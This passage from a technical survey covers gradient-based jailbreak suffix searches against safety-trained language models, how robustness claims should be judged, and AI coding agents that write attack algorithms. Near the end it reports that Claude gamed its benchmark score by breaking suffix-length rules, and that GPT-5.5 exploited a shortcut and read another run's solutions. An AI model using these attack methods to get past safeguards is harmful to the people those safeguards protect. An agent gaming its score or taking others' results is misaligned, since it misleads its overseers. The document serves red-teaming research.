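$$g \leftarrow \mu g + (1 - \mu)\, g_t$$

Here *g*ₜ is the new gradient and μ is the share of the old one that the program keeps. Setting μ to 0.6 worked best overall. Momentum should matter most when the program takes the requests in turn, because the gradient then changes with every request and averaging steadies it. The results fit this expectation. On Vicuna-7B, with only 20 steps, momentum raised the success rate for single requests from 75% to 76%, and the average rate for a shared suffix from 38.1% to 48.6%. The second gain is less certain than it looks, because it comes from five runs whose results had a standard deviation of 15 points.

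Another idea, simulated annealing, is to accept a slightly worse suffix now and then, so that the search doesn't get stuck where no single change helps. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced GCG's last step with a random draw that favours low losses:

$$P(s_b) \propto e^{-(L(s_b) - L_{\min})/T}$$

*L*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest loss in the batch, and a higher temperature *T* makes worse suffixes more likely. On Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. It did not clearly rise when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

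*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed how the gradient ranks tokens. GCG's estimate multiplies the gradient by the displacement between two embeddings, so a distant token can score well even if most of its displacement doesn't reduce the predicted loss. Suppose the loss falls fastest in the direction (1, 0), at a rate of 1. A token at a displacement of (1, 0.1) has a predicted gain of 1, and a token at (1.5, 3) has a predicted gain of 1.5. GCG ranks the second token higher, although most of its displacement is perpendicular to the direction of fastest fall. *TAO-Attack* first keeps the tokens best aligned with that direction, and only then favours larger steps. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the success rate from 55% to 65% with the same target strings.

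### Returning to blended tokens

GBDA failed completely on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Like GBDA, newer methods search over blends of tokens, but they push each blend towards a single real token during the search, so less is lost when the blends are converted to real tokens at the end.

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, PGD, that keeps a table of weights, like GBDA's, and updates it by following the gradient. After each step, PGD makes two corrections. The first adjusts the weights at each position so that they are again non-negative and add up to 1, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The second limits how evenly the remaining weight can spread over different tokens. In one example, these corrections narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10. At every step, PGD also converts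 the weights to real tokens, computes their true loss and saves the best suffix so far.

With 60 seconds per request on Vicuna 1.3 7B, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. GCG completes only about 18 steps in that time, so these figures reflect each method's speed more than the success rate it could eventually reach. PGD matched GCG's results with as little as a tenth of the computation.

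Another method, ADC, tightens the restriction as the search progresses. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, let each position blend at most *S* tokens:

$$S = e^{w}$$

where *w* is the number of target tokens that the model still predicts wrongly. With five wrong tokens, each position can blend about 148 vocabulary tokens. With two wrong it can blend about 7, and with none wrong it must hold a single token. The blend therefore turns into real text as the search succeeds.

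Hu and colleagues also explain why a softmax, the usual way to keep weights positive, can trap a search like GBDA's. Under a softmax, the gradient for a token is proportional to the token's weight, so a weight near zero hardly moves again, even if the token would now be useful. ADC adjusts the weights directly, so a token's weight can rise again after falling near zero. ADC succeeded on 26.5% of requests to Zephyr R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG, on which earlier token searches had scored close to zero.

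A softmax can work with the right schedule, however. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) presents Soft-GCG, which uses the same Gumbel-softmax technique as GBDA but steadily lowers the temperature until each blend is close to a single token. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG, and succeeded more often. Cakar and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so it's unclear how many were harmful.

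All these methods produce a list of tokens, but a user types text. The tokenizer may split that text into different tokens from the ones the search found, and the suffix may then stop working. The version of PGD in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by converting the tokens to text and back.

### Changing the objective

GCG's loss depends only on the target string, so one way to improve it is to write a better target. Jia and colleagues added a phrase to the target calling the output harmful. This raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 54% to 82%, but the longer target was harder to reach, and the average search took 955 steps instead of 510. Combined with their multi-token updates and easy starting suffix, the new target achieved a 100% success rate in an average of 55 steps.

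Xu and colleagues argue that asking a model to admit harm conflicts with its safety training. TAO-Attack keeps the plain target *y* and adds a penalty for refusing after it:

$$L_1(x) = -\log p(y \mid x) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x, y)$$

Here *x* is the whole prompt including the suffix, *r* is a refusal, and α is 0.2. To get realistic refusals, the program first sends the model the request with random suffixes and records the answers. The loss falls when the target becomes more likely or when the refusal becomes less likely as a continuation of the target.

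Once the model's output begins with the target, the program switches to a second loss. It has the same form as the first, but replaces *r* with the text the model wrote after the target. That text is not harmful, because the search would otherwise have stopped, so the program pushes the model away from it and towards some other continuation. The searcher doesn't need to know what a harmful answer would contain. If refusals appear in three consecutive steps, the program returns to the first loss.

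With the same fixed starting suffix and up to 1,000 steps, TAO-Attack succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 68% for the full method of Jia and colleagues, and needed about half as many steps. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both methods reached 100%, with TAO-Attack averaging 21 steps and Jia and colleagues' method averaging 66.

Most of the gain seems to come from the new objective. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Xu and colleagues got a 65% success rate with their improved token ranking and the self-incriminating target. When they dropped that target and added the penalty on refusals, the rate rose to 100%. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. Adding the second loss reduced the average number of steps from 261 to 243.

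Other objectives use numbers from inside the model, such as attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next computation. *AttnGCG* (2024) adds a term to GCG's loss that shifts attention towards the suffix, and reports significant improvements. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) calls the gain marginal, and Jeong and colleagues found no consistent gain when they ran both methods on six models. AttnGCG did better than GCG on three models and worse on two, and its average was 61.7%, compared with 66.7% for GCG.

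Cakar and colleagues dropped the target string altogether. They relied on an earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues that the internal activations of a chat model differ between harmful and harmless instructions along a particular direction, and that removing this direction stops the model from refusing. Their search looks for a suffix that brings the activations close to zero along it:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l,\,p} \left( \frac{h_{l,p}(x) \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert} \right)^2$$

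Here *h* is the activation at layer *l* and position *p*, *d* is the refusal direction, and *N* is the number of layer and position pairs.

After 200 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 91% of the answers contained no standard refusal phrase, compared with 76% for GCG and 39% with no suffix. But the judge from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, rated only 1% of the answers harmful, and none of GCG's. The search had mostly changed how the model declined. The judge could recognize harmful answers, since it rated 62% of answers harmful when the researchers removed the refusal direction directly from the activations.

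### Moving the tokens

GCG puts its tokens after the request mainly by convention. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) examines placing them all before the request instead, and Jeong and colleagues allowed them between any two words. In a trial on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Jeong and colleagues took 50 requests, inserted five tokens at each possible position in turn and ran 100 steps of GCG. Placing the tokens at the end never gave the lowest loss, and the best position varied between requests.

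Such a scan is too slow for regular use, so SlotGCG estimates the best places from attention. It inserts one test token in every gap and runs the model once. It then measures how strongly the template tokens after the user's text attend to each test token in the upper half of the model's layers. Those template tokens come just before the answer and strongly influence it. SlotGCG divides 20 tokens among the gaps, giving more to those whose test tokens received more attention, and runs ordinary GCG on them. The preparation takes about 0.2 seconds.

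On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised GCG's success rate from 52% to 80% and cut the average successful search from 138 steps to about 41. The success rate didn't change on Mistral-7B or Qwen-2.5. The Llama models had resisted suffixes better than Mistral, but part of that resistance was evidently specific to tokens at the end of the request. An auditor who tested only suffixes would therefore have overestimated the Llama models' robustness.

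### When the target appears but the answer is harmless

A search can reach a low loss without getting a harmful answer. Jia and colleagues show GCG suffixes that make a model write the target opening and then decline in the next sentence. Xu and colleagues describe a less obvious failure, in which the model names a dangerous function in a piece of code and then writes a safe version of it. GCG's loss covers only the target text, so it doesn't measure whether the rest of the answer is harmful.

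The loss can even be low when the model doesn't produce the target. For example, the model might give the first token of a 20-token target a probability of only 0.1 and put most of the remaining probability on the start of a refusal. If every later token is almost certain once the first is in place, the total loss is about 2.3, or 0.12 per token. This low average looks like success, but greedy decoding starts with the refusal. Some versions of Soft-GCG reduce this risk by giving the first token five times the weight of the others.

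The search may also abandon a suffix that already works, because the model may comply in words that differ from the target while another suffix has a lower loss. An auditor should therefore generate and judge full answers during the search instead of relying on the loss to choose the final suffix. The REINFORCE method replaces the fixed target with an objective based on the meaning of the model's answers.

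Reasoning models make a fixed target harder to use because they write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. If the target is the opening of the answer, the search has to account for all of that reasoning, which can exceed 1,000 tokens and changes whenever the suffix changes. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) treats this as infeasible and instead places GCG's target at the start of the reasoning, though a model that has begun its reasoning with "Sure" can still reconsider before it answers.

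The opening of the answer still matters for some of these models. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) found that two of three current reasoning models complied far more often when the attacker wrote the first words of the answer. A suffix search can change only the prompt, so it has to find a suffix that gets the model to write that opening itself.

*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) instead searches for suffixes that delay the closing marker, so that the model reasons for longer than it needs to. Because this objective applies to the reasoning itself, the search doesn't require predicting the model's eventual answer.

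There is little direct evidence on harmful requests. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged only 4% of the answers to AdvBench requests harmful. The rate was 12.3% on requests for harmful code. They used 200 steps with 100 candidates each, less than a tenth of the number of candidates GCG usually tests, and the other models in the study had at most 1 billion parameters. The low rate could be due to the model's reasoning, its size, its safety training or the short search.

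## When a search fails: a robust model or a weak search

GCG's 4% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B could mean that the model is hard to attack, or only that a short search missed the prompts that work. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had the same problem shortly before GCG appeared, when they tried ARCA and GBDA on models set up as chatbots (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, 2023).

### ARCA and GBDA in a chat template

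Jones and colleagues had let ARCA choose every token of the prompt, including the ones just before the output. A chatbot's template doesn't allow this, so Carlini and colleagues began each prompt with a harmless conversation between a user and an assistant. They let the search choose up to 30 tokens of the user's text and ended the prompt with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. These tokens went either before the user's question or after it, where they are closer to the answer.

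The targets were toxic strings of one to three tokens, taken from Jones and colleagues' experiments. A search succeeded if the toxic text appeared anywhere in the model's answer. GPT-2 and LLaMA had no safety training. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned as a chat assistant, served as the safety-trained model in the comparison.

| Model | ARCA, after the question | ARCA, before the question | GBDA, after the question | GBDA, before the question |
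|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 84% | 67% | 16% | 12% |
| LLaMA | 61% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Vicuna | 8% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

ARCA's success rate on LLaMA was 61% when the tokens came after the question and 2% when they came before it. The search evidently had trouble controlling an answer from further away, since LLaMA had no safety training that could explain the drop. With the tokens after the question, ARCA's success rate on Vicuna was only 8%, but the gap between the two models doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning made Vicuna robust.

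The reported success rates on Vicuna are, if anything, slightly too high, because they include a few cases in which the model produced the toxic phrase and then added that it was joking.

These results could mean that Vicuna was robust, or that ARCA and GBDA were too weak to find prompts that exist.

### Testing the search on problems with known solutions

To find out which explanation was right, Carlini and colleagues used an idea from research on image classifiers. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues re-examined 13 published defences against altered images. They modified each defended model so that a successful attack was certain to exist, then ran the attack the defence's developers had used to evaluate it. If the attack failed even on the modified model, its failure on the original was no evidence of robustness.

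The modification replaced only the network's last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a new last layer to give one label to an image and its lightly altered copies, and a different label to copies altered by the maximum amount allowed. Every copy altered by the maximum amount was then a successful attack. They also tried random alterations to make sure that guessing wouldn't pass the test.

The original evaluations of 11 of the 13 defences failed this test. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. They compare a failed test to an error in a mathematical proof, where the theorem may still be true but the proof no longer supports it.

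For language models, Carlini and colleagues built problems with known solutions by brute force:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as the word "Barack".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it, up to a million, and record the model's next token each time. After "Barack" it is almost always "Obama".
3. Choose the rarest output that appeared, one that only about one sequence in a million produces. If the text before "Barack" opens a bracket, for example, the model may close the bracket instead of writing "Obama".
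4. Ask the search to find any sequence that produces this rare output when it stands in front of the same text.

At least one solution exists, because brute force has already found it. The search may find a different one, and that counts too. Carlini and colleagues built eight sets of such problems, in which the search could set 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They then made the problems easier by allowing more tokens than the known solution needed. The average success rates on GPT-2 were:

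| Tokens the search could set | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as in the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed nearly nine in ten solutions, and still missed more than two thirds when given ten times the tokens. The solutions were a small share of all possible sequences but still numerous. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so if one in a million works, there are about 2,500 solutions of that length. At the same rate, there are about 10⁴¹ ten-token solutions.

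ARCA did better than guessing. With the settings Jones and colleagues used, a ten-token search computes at most 16,000 exact scores. That many random guesses would find a one-in-a-million output only about 1.6% of the time. But ARCA still missed most of the solutions known to exist, so a failed search can't show that a model has none.

The test used only GPT-2, because brute force on larger models would have taken too much compute. Carlini and colleagues expected a search that failed on GPT-2 to do no better on safety-trained models, which are harder to attack. The rare outputs weren't toxic, and the problems were difficult specifically because fixed text always separated the searched tokens from the output. The results therefore undermine the evidence that Vicuna was robust without showing that it was vulnerable.

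### The conjecture and GCG

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search might make safety-trained models produce harmful text. Besides the failed tests, they had evidence from models that accept images, which convert an image into embeddings and process them alongside those of the text. Ordinary gradient descent works on pixels, and within 500 steps it found images that made every model they tried, including one trained with RLHF, produce the chosen toxic text in 100% of cases.

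The language model could therefore produce the text given the right embeddings. But there may have been no sequence of real tokens with a similar effect, because tokens offer only a limited set of embeddings, while an image can supply nearly any.

Later the same year, GCG showed that the earlier failures on Vicuna were due to weak search. Zou and colleagues, who included Carlini and Nasr, cited those failures and then made Vicuna-7B output exact harmful strings in 88% of cases. The strings averaged 16 tokens, much longer than the ones ARCA had mostly failed to produce. The comparison with ARCA isn't exact, because Zou and colleagues used no preceding conversation and let the searched tokens fill the whole user message.

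Zou and colleagues write that the elements of GCG already existed in very similar forms and that combining them carefully made the attack reliable. So Vicuna's apparent robustness disappeared after a small change to AutoPrompt, a search method published in 2020.

### Better searches on Llama-2 and Zephyr R2D2

GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat was lower than on most models of the time, and again the cause might have been a robust model or a weak search. In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues suspected that the cause was the gradient GCG uses, which often ranks replacement tokens badly.

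A language model consists of a stack of blocks. Each block computes something from its input and adds the result to that input:

$$z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m)$$

Here *z*ₘ is the input to block *m* and *R*ₘ is the block's own computation. The gradient passes back through the block along two routes, one through the unchanged copy of *z*ₘ and one through *R*ₘ. Li and colleagues found that in most blocks of Llama-2-7B-Chat the two contributions partly cancelled each other. Halving the contribution of *R*ₘ in every block raised the share of searches that produced the exact target string from 54% to 72%. Reducing the contribution of the unchanged copy instead lowered this share to zero.

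They also replaced the gradient at one token position in a middle layer with a direction based on how far the search had already moved the activations there. With both changes, 87% of searches produced the exact target. The share of answers that the HarmBench judge rated harmful rose from 38% to 68%.

The 38% comes from a small version of GCG that tests only 20 candidates per step on the Llama and Mistral models, instead of the usual 512. The full version did somewhat better but took 85 minutes per suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 3 minutes for the others:

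| Model | Small GCG | Full GCG | Small GCG with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38% | 44% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 40% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74% | 92% | 93% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 59% | 61% | 68% |

On Mistral, full GCG already succeeded nearly as often as the improved search, so the only remaining gain was speed. On the Llama models, GCG missed many prompts that a better search could find.

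The result of a search also depends on luck. Li and colleagues ran the small version of GCG ten times on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each time looking for one suffix that would work on many requests, and tested each suffix on 510 new requests. The success rate averaged 27% but ranged from 0.4% to 56%. Someone who ran the search only once could have concluded that the model was almost immune or that it failed on half of all requests. The improved search averaged 60% and ranged from 35% to 87%.

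Zephyr R2D2, whose developers trained it on GCG attacks, is a harder case. The table compares it with Zephyr-7B-β, which did not have this training, on 200 requests from HarmBench. Hu and colleagues measured the success rates for ADC+ using HarmBench's settings and took the other rates from HarmBench. ADC+ is a version of ADC that switches to GCG for up to 100 steps if it has not yet succeeded. PAIR and TAP use a second language model, rather than a token search, to write a prompt in ordinary sentences and revise it after each failure.

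| Method | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90.5% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 79.5% | 0% |
| ADC+ | 100% | 26.5% |
| PAIR | 70% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 83% | 76.5% |

ADC+ found suffixes for about a quarter of the requests, although its maximum compute is only about two thirds of GCG's. A test with GCG alone would have made the training look completely successful. TAP's success rate was nearly the same on both models. The training had made suffixes much harder to find but had done little about prompts in plain language.

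### Search algorithms written by AI agents

In these cases, people improved the search by hand. *Claudini* (2026) used AI coding agents instead. Each agent started with a library of 33 published methods, including ARCA, GBDA, GCG and ADC, along with their scores. In each round, the agent studied the earlier results, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it and used its score to plan the next one. The agents did not write adversarial prompts themselves. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

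The score was the average token-forcing loss that an algorithm reached with a fixed number of FLOPs. The researchers estimated the cost of one forward and one backward pass as:

$$C_{\text{forward}} = 2N(i+o) \qquad C_{\text{backward}} = 4N(i+o)$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, not counting embeddings, and *i* and *o* are the numbers of input and output tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a 15-token suffix and a 10-token target, a forward pass takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. A budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs allows roughly 290,000 forward passes, slightly more than the number of exact losses that a full GCG search computes. A fixed budget prevents an algorithm from scoring well just because it runs longer.

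Each target was a random sequence of ten tokens, so an algorithm couldn't do well by exploiting a model's tendency to continue an affirmative opening. For the same reason, the researchers removed parts of the published methods that specifically handle refusals, such as TAO-Attack's penalty. The main run had 100 experiments. It started on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the researchers switched to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B when progress stalled.

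Some of the 33 methods might have done badly only because their settings didn't suit the task. To check this, the researchers used Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, on the 25 best methods. Optuna ran 100 trials per method on Qwen-2.5-7B and reached a lowest training loss of 1.41. Claude got below that loss by its sixth experiment and eventually reached 0.12. Optuna's later settings continued to improve results on the training targets but not on new ones.

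The agent's advantage on new targets varied greatly between models. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) for the best published method with its usual settings, the best after tuning, and Claude's version 82, which tied for the lowest average loss over the five models.

| Model | Best published method | Best tuned method | Claude's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
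| Llama-2-7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

Version 82 was far ahead on Qwen and Llama-3-8B, but on Llama-2-7B it did worse than ordinary GCG, which reached 4.15. An auditor who relies on the search with the best average result may therefore miss failures that an older method would find.

### The test on Meta-SecAlign

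The researchers then tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign, a pair of models based on Llama 3 and adversarially trained to resist prompt injection. These models keep the user's trusted instructions separate from untrusted text, such as a document the user wants summarised. In each of 50 test cases, they put an injected instruction and a 20-token suffix in the untrusted text. The attack succeeded if the model output one chosen word instead of following the user's instructions.

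On the 70-billion-parameter model, the best algorithms from the agents Claude and Kimi K2.6 each succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 92% for an algorithm from GPT-5.5 and 82% for the best tuned baseline. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Kimi's algorithm reached 92% and Claude's 84%, both ahead of every baseline. The compute budget was 10¹⁷ FLOPs on the smaller model and 10¹⁸ on the larger, which allowed about the same number of passes on each.

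The agents had developed these algorithms on unrelated models a tenth the size of the larger Meta-SecAlign model, with no prompt injection and no meaningful targets. The algorithms' success on a hardened model suggests that better general optimisation was enough to overcome its defence, without a trick aimed at that defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that Meta-SecAlign was vulnerable to a search that needs no gradients. On a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, that search succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks.

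The 100% figure is a limited measure of practical risk. The target was a single harmless word, and the researchers ran the larger model compressed to four bits per weight. They also fed it tokens directly, so some of the suffixes might not work as typed text.

The agents also produced algorithms that clearly outperformed the published methods against an open safeguard model, which checks messages for unsafe content.

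### Old ideas and false improvements

The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm in the agents' work. The agents mostly combined published methods and adjusted their settings. Claude and Kimi, working separately, both combined Hu and colleagues' ADC with Li and colleagues' reduced gradients. Both ideas were published in 2024, before Meta-SecAlign existed. A developer who tested the model against each method separately would still not have known how well it resisted the two combined.

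The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had stopped improving. The agents also depended heavily on their library of 33 methods. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on Qwen was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. *Claudini* presents its results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, partly because the agents had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a human researcher can test parts of an attack.

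In one run, Claude ran out of legitimate improvements and began to game the score. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points until one did well, and started new searches from the best suffix found in earlier searches. The training loss fell sharply, but the changes did not help on new targets.

GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix was longer than the target, so the algorithm could copy the target into its starting suffix, which the rules did not forbid. On Qwen, the algorithm reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets, the lowest of any agent's algorithm, but on Meta-SecAlign it did worse than the best tuned baseline. The researchers told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left it out of the main comparison. In another run, the same agent looked up the solutions of a Claude run that was sharing its GPUs and tried to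 build on them, so the researchers had to restart from an earlier point.

A low loss is therefore weak evidence of a better search until someone checks the search on new targets and a different task, as in the Meta-SecAlign test.

### What a success rate can establish

For any set of test cases, let *V* be the share for which at least one permitted prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. Nobody knows *V*, because nobody can try every prompt. A search *A* with a compute budget *B* can succeed only on cases that have a solution, so:

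$$\text{ASR}(A, B) \le V$$

The measured success rate is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. If the search succeeds on 90% of cases, at least 90% have a solution, but if it succeeds on only 2%, the true share could be anything from 2% to 100%. Carlini and colleagues note that adversarial examples likewise give a lower bound on error in safety-critical systems when formal verification is impossible.

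Several searches together give a better bound than any one of them. If one search solves 40 of 100 cases and another solves 30, including 15 that the first missed, then *V* is at least 55%. The inequality also requires every counted success to be real. If the judge accepts harmless answers, such as Vicuna's remark that it was only joking, the measured rate can be higher than *V*.

The value of *V* depends on which prompts are permitted. For Zephyr R2D2, ADC+ shows that at least 26.5% of the requests have a working 20-token suffix. TAP shows that at least 76.5% have a working prompt of some kind, but that doesn't raise the lower bound for suffixes. A developer who wants to know whether users can get harmful answers should count any prompt users could send.

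The bound also makes it hard to measure how much a defence helps. GCG's rate was 90.5% on Zephyr-7B-β and 0% on R2D2, but each number is only a lower bound for its own model, so the difference between them is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the defence's effect. R2D2's training may have removed the working suffixes or only made them harder for GCG to find. ADC+ found working suffixes for at least a quarter of the requests, so for those the training had only made them harder to find.

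Nasr and colleagues found the same problem when they attacked 12 recent defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They chose and tuned the attack for each defence, and against most of them it succeeded in more than 90% of cases. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69%, while human attackers, as a group, succeeded in all of them, so even a strong search missed attacks that people found.

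Nasr and colleagues accept that experiments cannot prove a defence robust, since a critic can always imagine a stronger search. In their view, the most an experiment can do is try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail. Such failures can still add up to good evidence that a model really is robust. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that by 2022 adversarial training for image classifiers had withstood years of stronger attacks, while most other defences had not.

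A failed search is stronger evidence that a model is robust when the search is good at finding solutions that exist. An auditor who reports a 2% success rate should therefore also report the search method, its budget, the number of runs and how often the same search solves comparable problems with known solutions. The 2% is fairly reassuring if the search solves 95% of those problems, but if it solves only 11%, as ARCA did on GPT-2, the low rate mostly reflects a weak search.

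## What changes as models grow

A search that finds working suffixes on a small model may miss them on a large one. Tan and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier studies had mostly attacked models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. A low success rate on a larger model could mean that size makes models robust, or that the search was too short, since each step takes more compute on a larger model.

### The cost of a search

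As before, a forward pass costs about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token and a backward pass about 4. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) still uses GCG's original settings of 500 steps with 512 candidates each. Suppose the request, suffix and target string come to 100 tokens. On a model with 7 billion parameters, computing the exact losses then costs

$$500 \times 512 \times 100 \times 2 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

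Running the search on a model with 70 billion parameters takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations, ten times as many as on a model with 7 billion. Computing the gradients adds less than 1%, since each step needs only one backward pass but 512 forward passes to test the candidate prompts.

A model's total parameter count can overstate how much compute the search takes. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through only some of its weights. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, put this at roughly 3 billion parameters per forward pass. The search above would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs on GPT-OSS-20B, less than half of what it would take on an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

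Caching reduces the computation in each step. The 512 candidates differ only in the suffix, but a simple program reprocesses the request for each one. It could instead store the intermediate results for the request (the model's "keys" and "values") and reuse them. *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 78 tokens in a HarmBench request and 93 in its target. A suffix usually has 20, so reusing the stored results should save processing about 78 of every 191 tokens, or 41%.

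Caching the request's results cut running time by about 40% without reducing the success rate, across six methods of finding suffixes and five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. An ordinary cache holds a separate copy of these results for each candidate suffix, which can fill the GPU's memory. Wang and colleagues instead kept one copy and expanded it temporarily, one layer at a time, which halved peak memory use.

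Caching saves about the same share of the computation at every model size, so a search on the 70-billion-parameter model still takes ten times as much. Caching helps much less when the searched tokens come before the request, because each candidate then changes the results for all later tokens.

### Equal steps or equal compute

A researcher comparing two model sizes has to decide whether to give both the same compute or the same number of search steps. With a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs for each model, the search above completes about 140 steps on the 7-billion-parameter model and 14 on the 70-billion-parameter one. A lower success rate on the larger model would be unsurprising, even if working suffixes were equally easy to find on both. If both models get 500 steps, the search tests the same number of candidates on each but uses ten times the compute on the larger.

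Running the same number of search steps on each model is the better way to test whether suffixes are harder to find in larger models, though a comparison at equal compute is more relevant to an attacker with a fixed number of GPUs.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used a third measure, the cost of the search as a share of the cost of pretraining. They estimated the latter as

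$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The developers of Pythia, a family of open base models, trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining cost about 1.8 × 10¹² FLOPs per parameter. The GCG search above costs about 5.1 × 10⁷ FLOPs per parameter. Its share of pretraining is therefore about 0.003% for every Pythia model, whatever its size, and comparing equal shares amounts to comparing equal steps.

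The same calculation shows that a developer can have enough compute to audit its own model even when the model is large. Howe and colleagues estimated that Alibaba trained the larger Qwen2.5 models on about 10.5 trillion tokens. One percent of the compute used to train one of these models would be enough for about 12,000 GCG searches on it. An outside auditor with a few GPUs doesn't have comparable compute.

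### Classifiers from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues ran the broadest of these size comparisons, mostly on classifiers. They replaced the last layer of ten Pythia models with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples per task. The modified models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The team did the same with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

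Classifiers make it easier to study how attack success changes as models grow. A program can check whether the label is wrong, so no judge is needed, and small models can do the tasks, which allows a comparison over three orders of magnitude of model size. Even the smallest Pythia model was more than 85% accurate on four of the six tasks. An attack counted as a success only if the model had classified the example correctly beforehand, so mistakes that a weak model would have made anyway did not inflate the success rate.

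Two of the tasks were to recognise spam emails and positive film reviews (the IMDB dataset). Two more, Helpful and Harmless, were to choose which of two conversations had the better assistant. In PasswordMatch, the task was to tell whether two strings were the same, and in WordLength, which of two words was longer. The researchers ran these last two tasks only on Pythia.

Each of the three attacks adds a suffix. GCG searched over 10 tokens with 128 candidates per step. BEAST, which needs no gradients, built a 25-token suffix one token at a time and kept the seven best versions at each stage. The third attack drew 10 random tokens up to 1,280 times.

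The GCG searches in the size comparison ran for only 10 steps on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch, and 2 on the other classification tasks. Each computed at most 1,280 exact losses, compared with 256,000 in a full GCG search. Howe and colleagues chose these settings to keep the success rates away from 0% and 100%, where differences between sizes would disappear. The rates can show whether one size is easier to attack than another, but they greatly understate what a longer search could achieve.

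Model size had no consistent effect on success rates. On IMDB, GCG's median success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest Pythia model to under 20% on the largest. On WordLength, size made no difference. On Spam, the success rate was higher on the Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than on the one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. BEAST and the random tokens gave similarly uneven results, so the inconsistency isn't specific to GCG.

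The exception was the one task in which the models wrote text, where robustness rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues gave the chat versions of Qwen2.5 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and used GPT-4o to judge whether they had answered. These were the only models in the comparison with safety training, and the researchers think this explains the trend.

Before any attack, the smallest chat model refused about 56% of the requests and the largest about 98%. The researchers attacked only requests that a model had refused, so the smallest model's test excluded the 44% it was least inclined to refuse. This should have made the model look more robust, but it was still the easiest to attack.

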